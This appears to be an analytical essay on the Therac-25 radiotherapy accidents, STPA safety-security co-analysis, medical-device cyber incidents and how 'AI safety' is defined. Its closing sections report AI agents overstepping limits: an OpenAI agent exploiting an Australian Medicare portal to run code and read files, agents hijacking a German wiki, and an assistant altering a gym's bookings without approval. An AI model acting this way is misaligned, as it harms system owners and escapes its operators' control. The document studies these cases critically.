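Still, the objection exposes a weakness in the test of intent. If a hospital clerk sends a patient's records to the wrong address without intending harm, the test classifies the mistake as a safety failure, but most people would call it a breach of security or privacy. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* holds that a loss of personal information has no direct safety element, whether or not an adversary caused it. The test of intent works well for physical injuries, such as those the Therac-25 caused, but less well for lost or leaked information.

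The remedies give a more practical reason for not classing the Tyler accidents as security failures. Passwords, permissions, keyed codes and records of who altered what protect against unauthorised changes, but they would rightly have allowed the operator's correction. The machine needed to compare the beam settings with the turntable's position just before it fired, using something other than the program that had set them both. This check would not depend on who changed the settings or why, so it would have stopped the beam whether the operator was careless or malicious.

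## Whether safety and security should be analysed together

Nancy Leveson favours protections such as a check that works whoever is at the console. She and Clark Turner published their independent study of the Therac-25 accidents in 1993, and she has argued for more than a decade that engineers should analyse safety and security together. The example of such a check is hard to dispute, but people disagree about how much of security it represents.

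### Leveson's argument

Leveson developed the idea with William Young, a US Air Force officer. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) pointed out that both professions exist to prevent losses, but found little evidence that the two had shared their recent advances. Security work often starts by asking who the attackers are, what they want and how they might get in. Young and Leveson proposed starting from unacceptable losses and asking what state the system must be in for them to happen.

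One reason to analyse safety and security together is that investigators often cannot establish intent. Nobody can now prove that the Therac-25 overdose in Marietta was an accident, although that is by far the most likely explanation. The machine needed the same repairs either way, so settling the question first would only have wasted time.

Another reason is that the loss is the same whatever the intent. Leveson makes this point in her chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), using the example of an explosion at a chemical plant, which harms the plant and its surroundings equally whether or not somebody caused it on purpose.

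Her most practical reason is that designers control the system but not the people who might attack it. There are many possible attackers and methods, and designers can easily prepare for the wrong ones. They can list the few unacceptable losses before they know much about the design. Removing a weakness also protects the system against attackers they never thought of, including insiders.

Whether to analyse safety and security together depends partly on how safety is defined. Leveson defines it as freedom from losses, whatever their cause, which makes security part of safety and a hazard nearly the same as a vulnerability. If safety means only freedom from unintended harm, the two stay separate. Leveson accepts that no definition is right or wrong, and defends hers as the one that leads to better solutions. By that standard, a joint analysis is justified if it finds problems or remedies that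 separate analyses miss.

Her main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The hazard was a centrifuge spinning too fast. She suggests a mechanical limiter or an analogue speed gauge, either of which would help as much against a software error as against a worm. The limiter gives the same kind of protection as the interlocks that AECL left out of the Therac-25.

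### STPA and its security extension

Leveson's method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats an accident as a loss of control over a system and not as a chain of broken parts, so it can deal with accidents in which every part did what its designers specified. Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, a set of MIT teaching slides, divides the method into four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
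2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning the commands that would create a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Work out the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

In the third step, the analyst considers four possibilities for every command. It may be missing when the system needs it, or given when it is dangerous. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it may stop too soon or last too long.

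The fourth step relies on the idea that every controller, human or software, acts on its own model of what it controls. Leveson's example is a computer that brakes an aircraft automatically after landing. If the wheel-speed reading briefly drops to zero, the computer may register the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake, even if nothing has broken.

STPA-Sec, the security extension, leaves the first three steps as they are. In the fourth, the analyst also asks how somebody could cause the same unsafe action on purpose. For the aircraft, an adversary might lead the computer to the same mistake by forging the wheel-speed reading, blocking it, or cutting the power to the sensors.

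### The Therac-25 as an illustration

STPA did not exist when AECL analysed the Therac-25 in 1983, and anyone who applies it now already knows where the faults were. The following analysis therefore illustrates the method but does not test it.

The loss to prevent is a patient's injury or death. The operator enters a prescription and commands the beam to start. The program sets the magnets, moves the turntable and turns on the beam. Feedback comes from the position switches, the ion chambers and the screen. The table shows the four possibilities for one command, "beam on".

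| How the command could be unsafe | On the Therac-25 |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The machine will not start, and the tumour gets too little radiation |
| Given when dangerous | The beam comes on with the turntable in the wrong position |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The beam comes on before the turntable has finished moving |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | The patient gets less or more than the prescribed dose |

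The second row covers the accidents with known causes, but its wording needs care. The unsafe action is turning on the beam when the equipment in its path does not suit the beam's strength. At Tyler the turntable was in the right position for the corrected prescription but the wrong one for the beam, so an analyst who took "wrong" to mean "different from the prescription" would have missed the fault that killed two people.

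The next table lists ways this could happen. An analyst using STPA would look for the first three, which are accidental. STPA-Sec adds the rest. The interlock in the last column is a circuit, separate from the computer, that blocks an X-ray-strength beam unless its own sensors detect the target and the flattening filter.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Does the interlock stop the beam? |
|---|---|---|
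| Editing error | The program keeps the old beam settings after moving the turntable for the new prescription | Yes |
| Counter overflow | The program skips the position check | Yes |
| Failed position switch | The program receives a false position | Yes, because the interlock has its own sensors |
| Someone makes the fast edit on purpose | The same as in the editing error | Yes |
| Someone alters the program | The program ignores the turntable | Yes, if the program cannot override the interlock |
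| Someone with tools bypasses the interlock | The last protection is gone | No |

A single interlock deals with five of the six causes, and its designer would not have needed to anticipate any of them. AECL's final repairs included a similar interlock on the bending magnet.

The example supports Leveson's claim that deliberate causes add only a few scenarios to the analysis. It is weaker evidence for STPA itself, since a fault tree with a single realistic entry for programming errors would have led analysts to the same interlock.

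It also shows where the joint approach becomes harder. An attacker who finds the mismatch blocked can choose another row of the first table. Someone with access to the console could prescribe 2,000 rads instead of 200, and the interlock would allow it because the beam and the turntable would match. A dose limit would catch that entry, but an attacker, unlike a programming error, could respond to the new protection by staying just below the limit.

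An interlock needs more independence to guard against attackers than to guard against accidents. In both cases it must not share a sensor or a program with the equipment it checks, but to guard against attackers it must also be out of their reach. A modern interlock with its own processor and a network connection might meet the first requirement but not the second.

### The objections

The best-known objection is that attackers adapt. In another chapter of the 2020 collection, Peter Blokland and Genserik Reniers write that safety managers can learn from statistics because the same kinds of accident recur. Attackers keep inventing new tactics, so past figures are less useful for predicting attacks, and Blokland and Reniers recommend other tools, such as game theory.

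This counts heavily against a joint analysis based on probabilities, but much less against STPA, which does not use them. The difficulty returns when designers have more scenarios than they can deal with and must prioritise. They can at least estimate which accidents are common, but to rank attacks they need to know what an attacker could achieve and would want to achieve, which the control structure does not show.

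Secrecy is a more serious problem for the method. STPA looks for commands that create hazards, but a thief can copy patients' records without affecting any command. Analysts can add "loss of information" to the losses in the first step, but the later steps don't naturally lead them to the places where information leaks. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2021) therefore proposes following data as well as commands through the system.

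Analysing safety and security together also raises a problem about openness. Bieder and Pettersen Gould note that safety research aims to be as open as possible, whereas security research may have to keep its results confidential. Security researchers often compromise by telling the manufacturer first and publishing once a repair is ready. That would have been a bad policy for the Therac-25, because the final repair plan came more than a year after the Tyler accidents and hospitals needed to know about the fault long before then.

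Menon and Vidalis observe that a security breach can continue undetected, while accidents are typically visible at once, and that security law therefore puts more weight on detection and forensics. The Therac-25 accidents don't fit this contrast well. The patients' burns were visible, but the Yakima hospital took more than a year to conclude that the machine had overdosed the first patient injured there.

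Bieder and Pettersen Gould describe airports where security screeners and safety staff have different training, use different technology and work in completely different ways. A software safety engineer may never have tried to break into a system, and a security specialist may not know what an unfiltered electron beam does to tissue. These differences are a good reason for them to analyse the same machine together rather than separately, as Young and Leveson propose with a method meant for a team of security, operations and subject experts.

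Joint analysis can also consider the adversary before the last step. *SAFE and Secure* (Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff, 2017) builds a model of the adversary into a different hazard analysis. It separates an error's immediate effect on a component from the error's cause. A component that receives a false position signal behaves the same way whether a switch failed or someone forged the signal, so the analyst can deal with the effect once and then consider its causes.

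### What the tests found

Leveson writes in her 2020 chapter that people have compared the system-theoretic approach with older methods about a hundred times, and that it did better every time. Companies made some of these comparisons on their own systems. The perfect record is somewhat suspicious, because a company that tried the method and disliked it would have little reason to say so publicly.

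One experiment with published details tested STPA for safety alone. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each system. The methods were STPA, fault trees, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts work out what would happen if each part failed.

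| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Share of requirement types covered | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 |

STPA was slower, but its users still found more per hour, about 23 per cent of the total against 21 for FMEA and 16 for fault trees. They may also have run short of time, since each session lasted two hours.

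Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, which normally means the share of the true answers that a method finds. Here the total was everything the students listed using all three methods, and the three shares add up to 100 per cent. The column therefore measures how long each method's list was relative to the others. A method that produced many trivial requirements would score well, and a dangerous fault that every group missed would not lower any method's score. The coverage figures are better evidence because they count different types of requirement. The experiment also had only nine group results, all from students with little experience of safety analysis.

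The joint method has had less testing. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, applied STPA and STPA-Sec to the Revolt, a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship. They then combined STPA-Sec with each of five established methods for finding security threats. One of these, a diagram of how data moved through the ship, revealed five threats that STPA-Sec had missed, mostly involving unencrypted data. None of the other four methods added more than two.

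The analysts' list of unacceptable losses included loss of information from the start, but the control diagram gave them little reason to ask whether a message was encrypted. This supports the objection about secrecy.

Torkildson and colleagues also tried doing the security analysis before the safety analysis and found more risks. They recommend looking for threats both before and after the safety analysis. But they had already analysed the same boat in the usual order, and people tend to notice more when they examine a system a second time. To test the order properly, they would have needed a second team that had never seen the boat.

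*Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) describes several limitations of STPA-Sec found in an analysis of a hybrid car's battery controls, and proposes changes to the method. According to *SAMD* (2026), which applies STPA-Sec to medical devices that use machine learning, three of the established software tools for STPA deal only with device failures. A fourth covers both safety and security but does little to automate the search for outside threats.

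The published tests moderately support using STPA to find software hazards. They also support using STPA-Sec alongside ordinary security methods, but not in place of them.

### Attacks and weaknesses in medical devices

The Therac-25 was not connected to other computers, but many medical devices now are. Anderson, in *Safety and Security*, a set of university lecture slides, describes a 2015 demonstration of tampering with an infusion pump over Wi-Fi, after which the FDA warned hospitals not to use the pump. He contrasts this with an estimate that poorly designed controls on hospital equipment kill about 2,000 people a year in Britain, a problem that manufacturers have found much easier to ignore. In his view, security scares have helped to draw attention to safety. This is a reason to work on safety and security together, whatever method of analysis is used.

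In 2017 a security weakness led to the recall of about 450,000 pacemakers made by St Jude Medical. Someone with suitable radio equipment could have changed a nearby patient's pacing or drained the pacemaker's battery. Nobody is known to have done it. Patients kept their implants and could have a clinic update the software in a few minutes.

The update could itself disable a pacemaker. According to the FDA, about 0.003 per cent of devices had stopped working completely in earlier updates. At that rate, updating 450,000 pacemakers would cause about 14 failures, in a clinic with staff at hand. Somebody had to consider this risk together with the risk of an attack, whose likelihood nobody could estimate, because a security team looking only at the weakness would have updated every device and a safety team looking only at the failure rate might have updated none. The FDA advised patients to discuss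 the update with their doctors.

In April 2021, a ransomware attack hit Elekta, a Swedish company that makes radiotherapy machines and the software hospitals use with them. Elekta took an online storage system out of service, and hospitals in the United States had to postpone cancer treatments. The attackers also gained access to patients' records. There were no reports of a machine delivering a wrong dose.

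The first harm belongs in the top row of the Therac-25 table, where the beam does not come on when the patient needs it. Tumours can recover during a break in treatment, so the delay endangered patients. An interlock would not have helped, because it is designed to keep the beam off. The theft of the records does not fit anywhere in the table. One attack therefore caused a loss that STPA is well suited to finding and another that it tends to miss.

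A ransomware attack on the university hospital in Düsseldorf in 2020 supports Leveson's doubts about intent. It disabled the hospital's systems, and ambulances had to take patients elsewhere. One woman died after her treatment was delayed, although prosecutors could not show that the delay had caused her death. The attackers had apparently meant to extort money from the university, and they gave up the decryption key when the police told them they had hit a hospital. They probably did not intend to endanger patients. The hospital needed a way to keep treating people without its computers, which would have been just as useful in a power cut.

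### American rules in 2026

Congress made cybersecurity a legal requirement for many new medical devices in December 2022, effective 29 March 2023. The requirement covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Manufacturers applying to sell one must submit a plan for dealing with weaknesses found after it goes on sale, show that they have processes for keeping it secure, and list its software components, including those from other companies.

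The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains what the agency expects. It replaced a June 2025 version, mainly to match the agency's new quality rules (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*). Unlike the law, the guidance is not binding.

The FDA takes a position between Leveson and her critics. It treats cybersecurity as part of device safety, so a manufacturer cannot show that a device is safe while ignoring attacks on it. But it describes security risk management as "distinct" from the safety process in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, because the possible harms and the factors used to assess them may differ. It wants the two processes linked, so that protecting against one kind of risk does not create a risk of the other kind.

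On present evidence, separate but linked analyses seem the most sensible arrangement. The two teams need a shared list of hazards and must check each other's remedies, but the security team also needs its own methods for finding leaks and following what attackers have learned. The link between the teams is the weak point, because a manufacturer could satisfy the guidance on paper with two departments that exchange documents but seldom talk.

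The Therac-25 would not be a cyber device under the 2022 law because it could not connect to the internet. The FDA's guidance would still apply, since it covers devices with no network connection, but the amount of security documentation the FDA expects depends on the security risk. The FDA notes that a device with a high software risk may have a small cybersecurity risk, as the Therac-25 would have had. Its makers could have submitted a short, accurate security assessment even though the machine's software would later kill patients.

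## How the case is used in teaching and in debates about AI

### A standard example

The accidents were famous before anyone had explained them properly. In July 1993, Leveson and Turner wrote that they were already among the most widely cited software-related accidents in safety-critical systems, and called them the most serious computer-related accidents to date, "at least nonmilitary and admitted".

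The article gave teachers the letters, dates and pseudocode, and it is still handed out in university software engineering courses. William Fleischman, in a paper about electronic voting machines, writes that the accidents are widely studied in courses on the ethical duties of computing professionals. He finds it hard to imagine that they did not influence two professional codes of ethics, the 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Software Engineering Code of 1999. His guess is reasonable, but the 1992 code predates the published investigation, so any influence on it probably came through earlier, less detailed accounts.

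The case suits classroom teaching because the Tyler software error fits on a page of pseudocode and students can follow it without knowing any radiotherapy. With more time, a lecturer can also cover the missing interlocks, the fault tree and the phone call from Marietta.

Fleischman uses the longer version of the case. He compares the Therac-25 and AECL with the electronic voting machines that many American states bought after the disputed presidential election of 2000, and with the companies that made them. He finds chronic "minor" malfunctions that staff had to explain away, missing documentation, and election boards that trusted the vendor much as the clinics had. The comparison works well for the organisations but less well for the threat, because a voting machine has to withstand people who search for its faults in order to change an election result, and the Therac-25 never faced such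 people.

### What the short versions leave out

Leveson and Turner complained that most earlier accounts blamed a software error "and stopped there". They thought this could be dangerous, because accidents seldom happen the same way twice and a reader who knows about only that error learns just how to prevent the last accident.

In *The deadly case of the Therac-25*, a short article, the healthcare technology analyst Beacher (2022) puts software bugs at the centre of the story. For example, he writes that if the operator changed the treatment from X-rays to electrons within eight seconds, the machine would give the dose but report that it had not. This explains the misleading screen but omits the cause of the injury, the mismatch between the beam and the turntable.

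Beacher also writes that Ray Cox, the Tyler patient, received treatment for radiation sickness immediately. In fact, a doctor sent him home. The article omits Verdon Kidd, who received a fatal dose three weeks later. A reader would think the hospital's main problem was recognising the overdose too late to save Cox, rather than failing to recognise it in time to save Kidd.

Beacher does list other causes, including inadequate testing and AECL's unwillingness to accept that its machine could be at fault, though many retellings are shorter than his.

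Blaming the accidents on a single bug resembles AECL's own thinking at the time. The company blamed a switch after Hamilton and an editing error after Tyler, and dealt with each, but another overdose followed at Yakima. Leveson and Turner answered that "there will always be another bug". The single-bug account also leaves out the three accidents of 1985, whose causes nobody established.

Writers who favour a particular remedy have a reason to look for a single root cause. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, summarise the costs and root causes of major software failures over 40 years to argue for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. As they say, a proof can find errors that testing misses, but proving that the Therac-25's code met its specification would have helped Cox and Kidd only if AECL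 had specified that the turntable's position must match the beam.

The short version is still useful in a lecture on race conditions, where a page of pseudocode is about the right length. It misleads when the lecturer concludes from it that better programming would have made the machine safe.

### How typical was it?

Leveson and Turner thought coding errors were unusual in computer-related accidents and flawed requirements much more common. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie published a count in 1994 that allows a rough check of this view, and reprinted it in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

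MacKenzie tried to find every accidental death in the world, through 1992, in which a computer was an important cause. He read through *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann had long collected reports of computer failures. For each death, he looked for an official inquiry or an independent investigation. He counted any programmable electronic device as a computer, including pacemakers and most industrial robots, and usually kept cases with thin evidence.

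| Main cause | Deaths | Share of 1,075 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" | 92% |
| Physical causes, mostly radio interference | 48 | 4% |
| Software error | 30 | 3% |
| Too little information | 9 | 1% |

He gave the total as 1,100, plus or minus 1,000. Stricter definitions would cut it sharply, and he thought unreported cases might add as many as 1,000 more. He knew he was missing many factory accidents, which newspapers seldom report, and his sources were overwhelmingly in English.

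Three disasters account for 816 of the deaths. One was the crash of a sightseeing flight in Antarctica. In the other two, Soviet forces shot down one airliner and American forces another. Without these disasters, the share of deaths due to software error rises from 3 to 12 per cent.

The 30 deaths from software error come from two entries in MacKenzie's table. In February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A tiny error in the battery's timekeeping had grown to about a third of a second over 100 hours. The other two deaths are those of Cox and Kidd. MacKenzie left out the Yakima patient who died in 1987 because the man already had terminal cancer.

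MacKenzie attributed two of about thirty entries to software errors, which fits Leveson and Turner's view that coding errors were unusual, but the support is weaker than it looks. He points out that a software error leaves no broken part for investigators to find, so some of the deaths he attributed to other causes may have involved one. His categories also differ from theirs, since a faulty requirement could fall under "interaction between people and computers", along with a pilot's slip.

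A good case in that category to study alongside the Therac-25 began in 1982, when the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in England started using a computer to plan a type of radiotherapy. Staff had always corrected the dose by hand for the distance between the radiation source and the patient's skin, and they kept doing so because they did not realise that the program already made the correction. About 1,000 patients received too little radiation before a new planning system exposed the mistake in 1991. Many of them would have died of their cancers anyway, and the clinical assessment was that the error had caused tens of deaths rather than hundreds.

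That is probably several times the Therac-25's toll. No patient was burned, no alarm went off, and the program calculated what its designers intended. If MacKenzie's figures are any guide, this is much closer to the usual computer-related accident than Tyler is.

MacKenzie thought the Therac-25 deaths were perhaps the only ones on his list that no critic could argue away by changing a definition, which may partly explain the case's popularity. Other cases are far less settled. Patients died when London's new ambulance dispatch system failed in late 1992, but MacKenzie excluded them because the coroners seem to have thought faster ambulances would not have saved them. Bernardi and colleagues, however, attribute an estimated 20 to 30 casualties to the same failure.

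He also asked why such an error-prone technology had killed so few people. By comparison, 4,274 people died in British traffic accidents in 1992 alone. He answered that designers had distrusted computers and surrounded them with hardware interlocks and backup systems. If he was right, the Therac-25 was unusual more because AECL had dropped that protection than because its code contained an error. The Therac-20 in Chicago had the same error, but its hardware interlocks kept the error from killing anyone, so it could not have appeared in his table.

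Repeating the count from the same source would be difficult. Neumann (2015) warned in *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* that many recent cases were missing from his index, which had become harder to maintain.

### "AI safety" and "AI security"

Writers on AI disagree about whether "safety" covers only accidents. Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, and the Therac-25 closely fits their idea of a safety failure, although they do not mention it. They object to the looser usage of the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. Under that usage, a criminal who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code has exposed a safety problem, whereas Lin and colleagues would call it a security problem.

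They trace the broad usage to the field's origins in the mid-2000s, when people who worried about future machines more capable than humans called their subject "AI safety". The term meant protecting humanity from such machines, and hackers were not the main concern. The field kept the name as its list of worries grew.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who come from critical systems engineering, also note that AI researchers use "safety" as an umbrella term. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they keep the older engineering sense, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings.

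A Royal Society (2026) article introducing a journal issue on safety-critical AI defines safety as fulfilling functional requirements so as to operate reliably, and security as withstanding "malicious or inadvertent perturbations". An operator's quick correction of a typing error is clearly an inadvertent perturbation, so the Tyler accidents would count as security failures, which is far from the usual meaning of the term. The definition of safety is also close to what Leveson calls reliability.

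In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute. Bloomfield and Rushby had presented their paper at one of the institute's conferences in November 2024. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make weapons, launch cyber-attacks or commit crimes, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, the new name would exclude harm that nobody intended. In practice the institute has continued to work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, so its name doesn't reliably indicate what it studies.

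That same month, the safety engineer John McDermid gave a keynote on the subject at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in York (University of York, *CfAA team brings fresh perspectives to Safety Critical Systems Symposium*, 2025). In *AI Safety and Security* (2025), he dates safety engineering to the 1950s and cyber security to the 1960s. He writes that engineers have long known that an attack on a computer can injure people, but that the two disciplines "have not been well integrated". He thinks AI challenges them both separately and jointly, and he looks for concerns they share. That is more useful than arguing over names, because some failures fall under both disciplines.

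### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out the many steps of a task. This one was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run its own instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of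 files and created a small test file. OpenAI told the Australians it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

When the government announced the breach in September, it said the agent had accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

For the agency that runs the portal, this was an ordinary security failure, in which an outsider used a vulnerability to get in without permission. But as Lin and colleagues describe it, a security problem also requires an adversary who intends to attack. OpenAI said that its models had taken "actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). If that is true, no person intended the break-in.

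The lawyer Blaine Hattie told the magazine that an AI agent "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all", because it has no legal personality. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the intent or knowledge, which he thought would be very difficult. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, thought OpenAI's use of the word "misaligned" for such behaviour was a bit disingenuous "because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles".

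McKay's remark identifies what makes the case hard. The Tyler accidents involved neither malice nor a search for weaknesses, while the Medicare case involved a search for them, apparently without malice.

| Question | Tyler, 1986 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person intend harm? | No | Apparently not |
| Did the user have permission? | Yes | No |
| Did anyone or anything look for a way around the controls? | No | Yes, the agent |
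| Could past use show how likely the failure was? | Roughly | Hardly, since the agent could try new routes |

The third question matters more than the first when choosing protection, because a portal's owner needs the same defences against an agent that keeps trying doors as against a burglar. The first question still matters when deciding whom to punish, and Hattie's point stands. The test of intent works well for the Therac-25 partly because both questions have the same answer in that case.

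OpenAI's own product had done something harmful that the company says it did not want, which is a safety failure even under the narrow definition. Calling the breach a security failure for the portal's owner and a safety failure for OpenAI seems better than putting it in a single category.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, commented on an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system without approval. The assistant reserved classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. No attacker was involved, only a user who wanted a place in a class, but the agency applied its security guidance on AI agents without waiting for the definitions to be settled.

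### What carries over to AI

The most transferable lesson of the Therac-25 is that a safety check should be independent of the system it checks. AECL trusted one program both to set up the beam and to check it. An AI agent that decides for itself which websites it may enter similarly lacks an independent check. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. Like an interlock, that works regardless of what the program is trying to do or why. It would also have made the agent much less useful for research, so a more realistic safeguard would limit it to an approved list of sites, enforced by something the agent could not alter.

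The slow and partial reporting also resembles the Therac-25 case. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the event. It wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had also failed to disclose an earlier incident, in which a group of its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

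OpenAI still did better than AECL in one respect. It found the Medicare breach itself by searching its records of past agent runs, and it eventually told the victim, whereas AECL's staff reportedly told the Tyler hospital that they knew of no other overexposures. OpenAI could do this only because it had the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing incident reports are not enough for understanding what agents do, and that investigators need structured information such as the user's prompts. At Tyler, the equivalent information came from the operator's memory of what she had typed.

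Medical AI resembles the Therac-25 less than the warnings suggest. Beacher calls the machine a "black box", meaning that its users could see only what went in and what came out, and compares it with modern AI. But the only reason hospitals could not see inside it was that AECL kept the code to itself. AECL's own engineers could find the counter error once they looked.

A model that learns to read scans from thousands of examples has no faulty line of code to find, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings that no programmer wrote. If it misses a tumour, the maker can retrain it but cannot know that this particular fault has gone, as AECL could after moving one instruction to the end of another routine. Retraining may also change the model's answers on other scans. The ordinary code around the model can still contain bugs.

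In one respect, a maker can learn more from testing an AI system that reads medical scans than from testing the Therac-25. Thousands of normal treatments revealed almost nothing about the Tyler error, but if an AI system misreads 2 per cent of scans, its maker can find this out by testing it on any large set of scans with known diagnoses, provided that they resemble those the hospital will give it.

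An interlock is harder to design for an AI system that reads medical scans. On the Therac-25 the dangerous state was easy to define, and a switch and a current sensor could have detected it in milliseconds. No comparable device can detect a missed tumour, because finding the error requires a second reading of the scan. Where an AI system recommends a radiation dose, a fixed upper limit would still stop the worst errors, regardless of how the system arrived at the figure.
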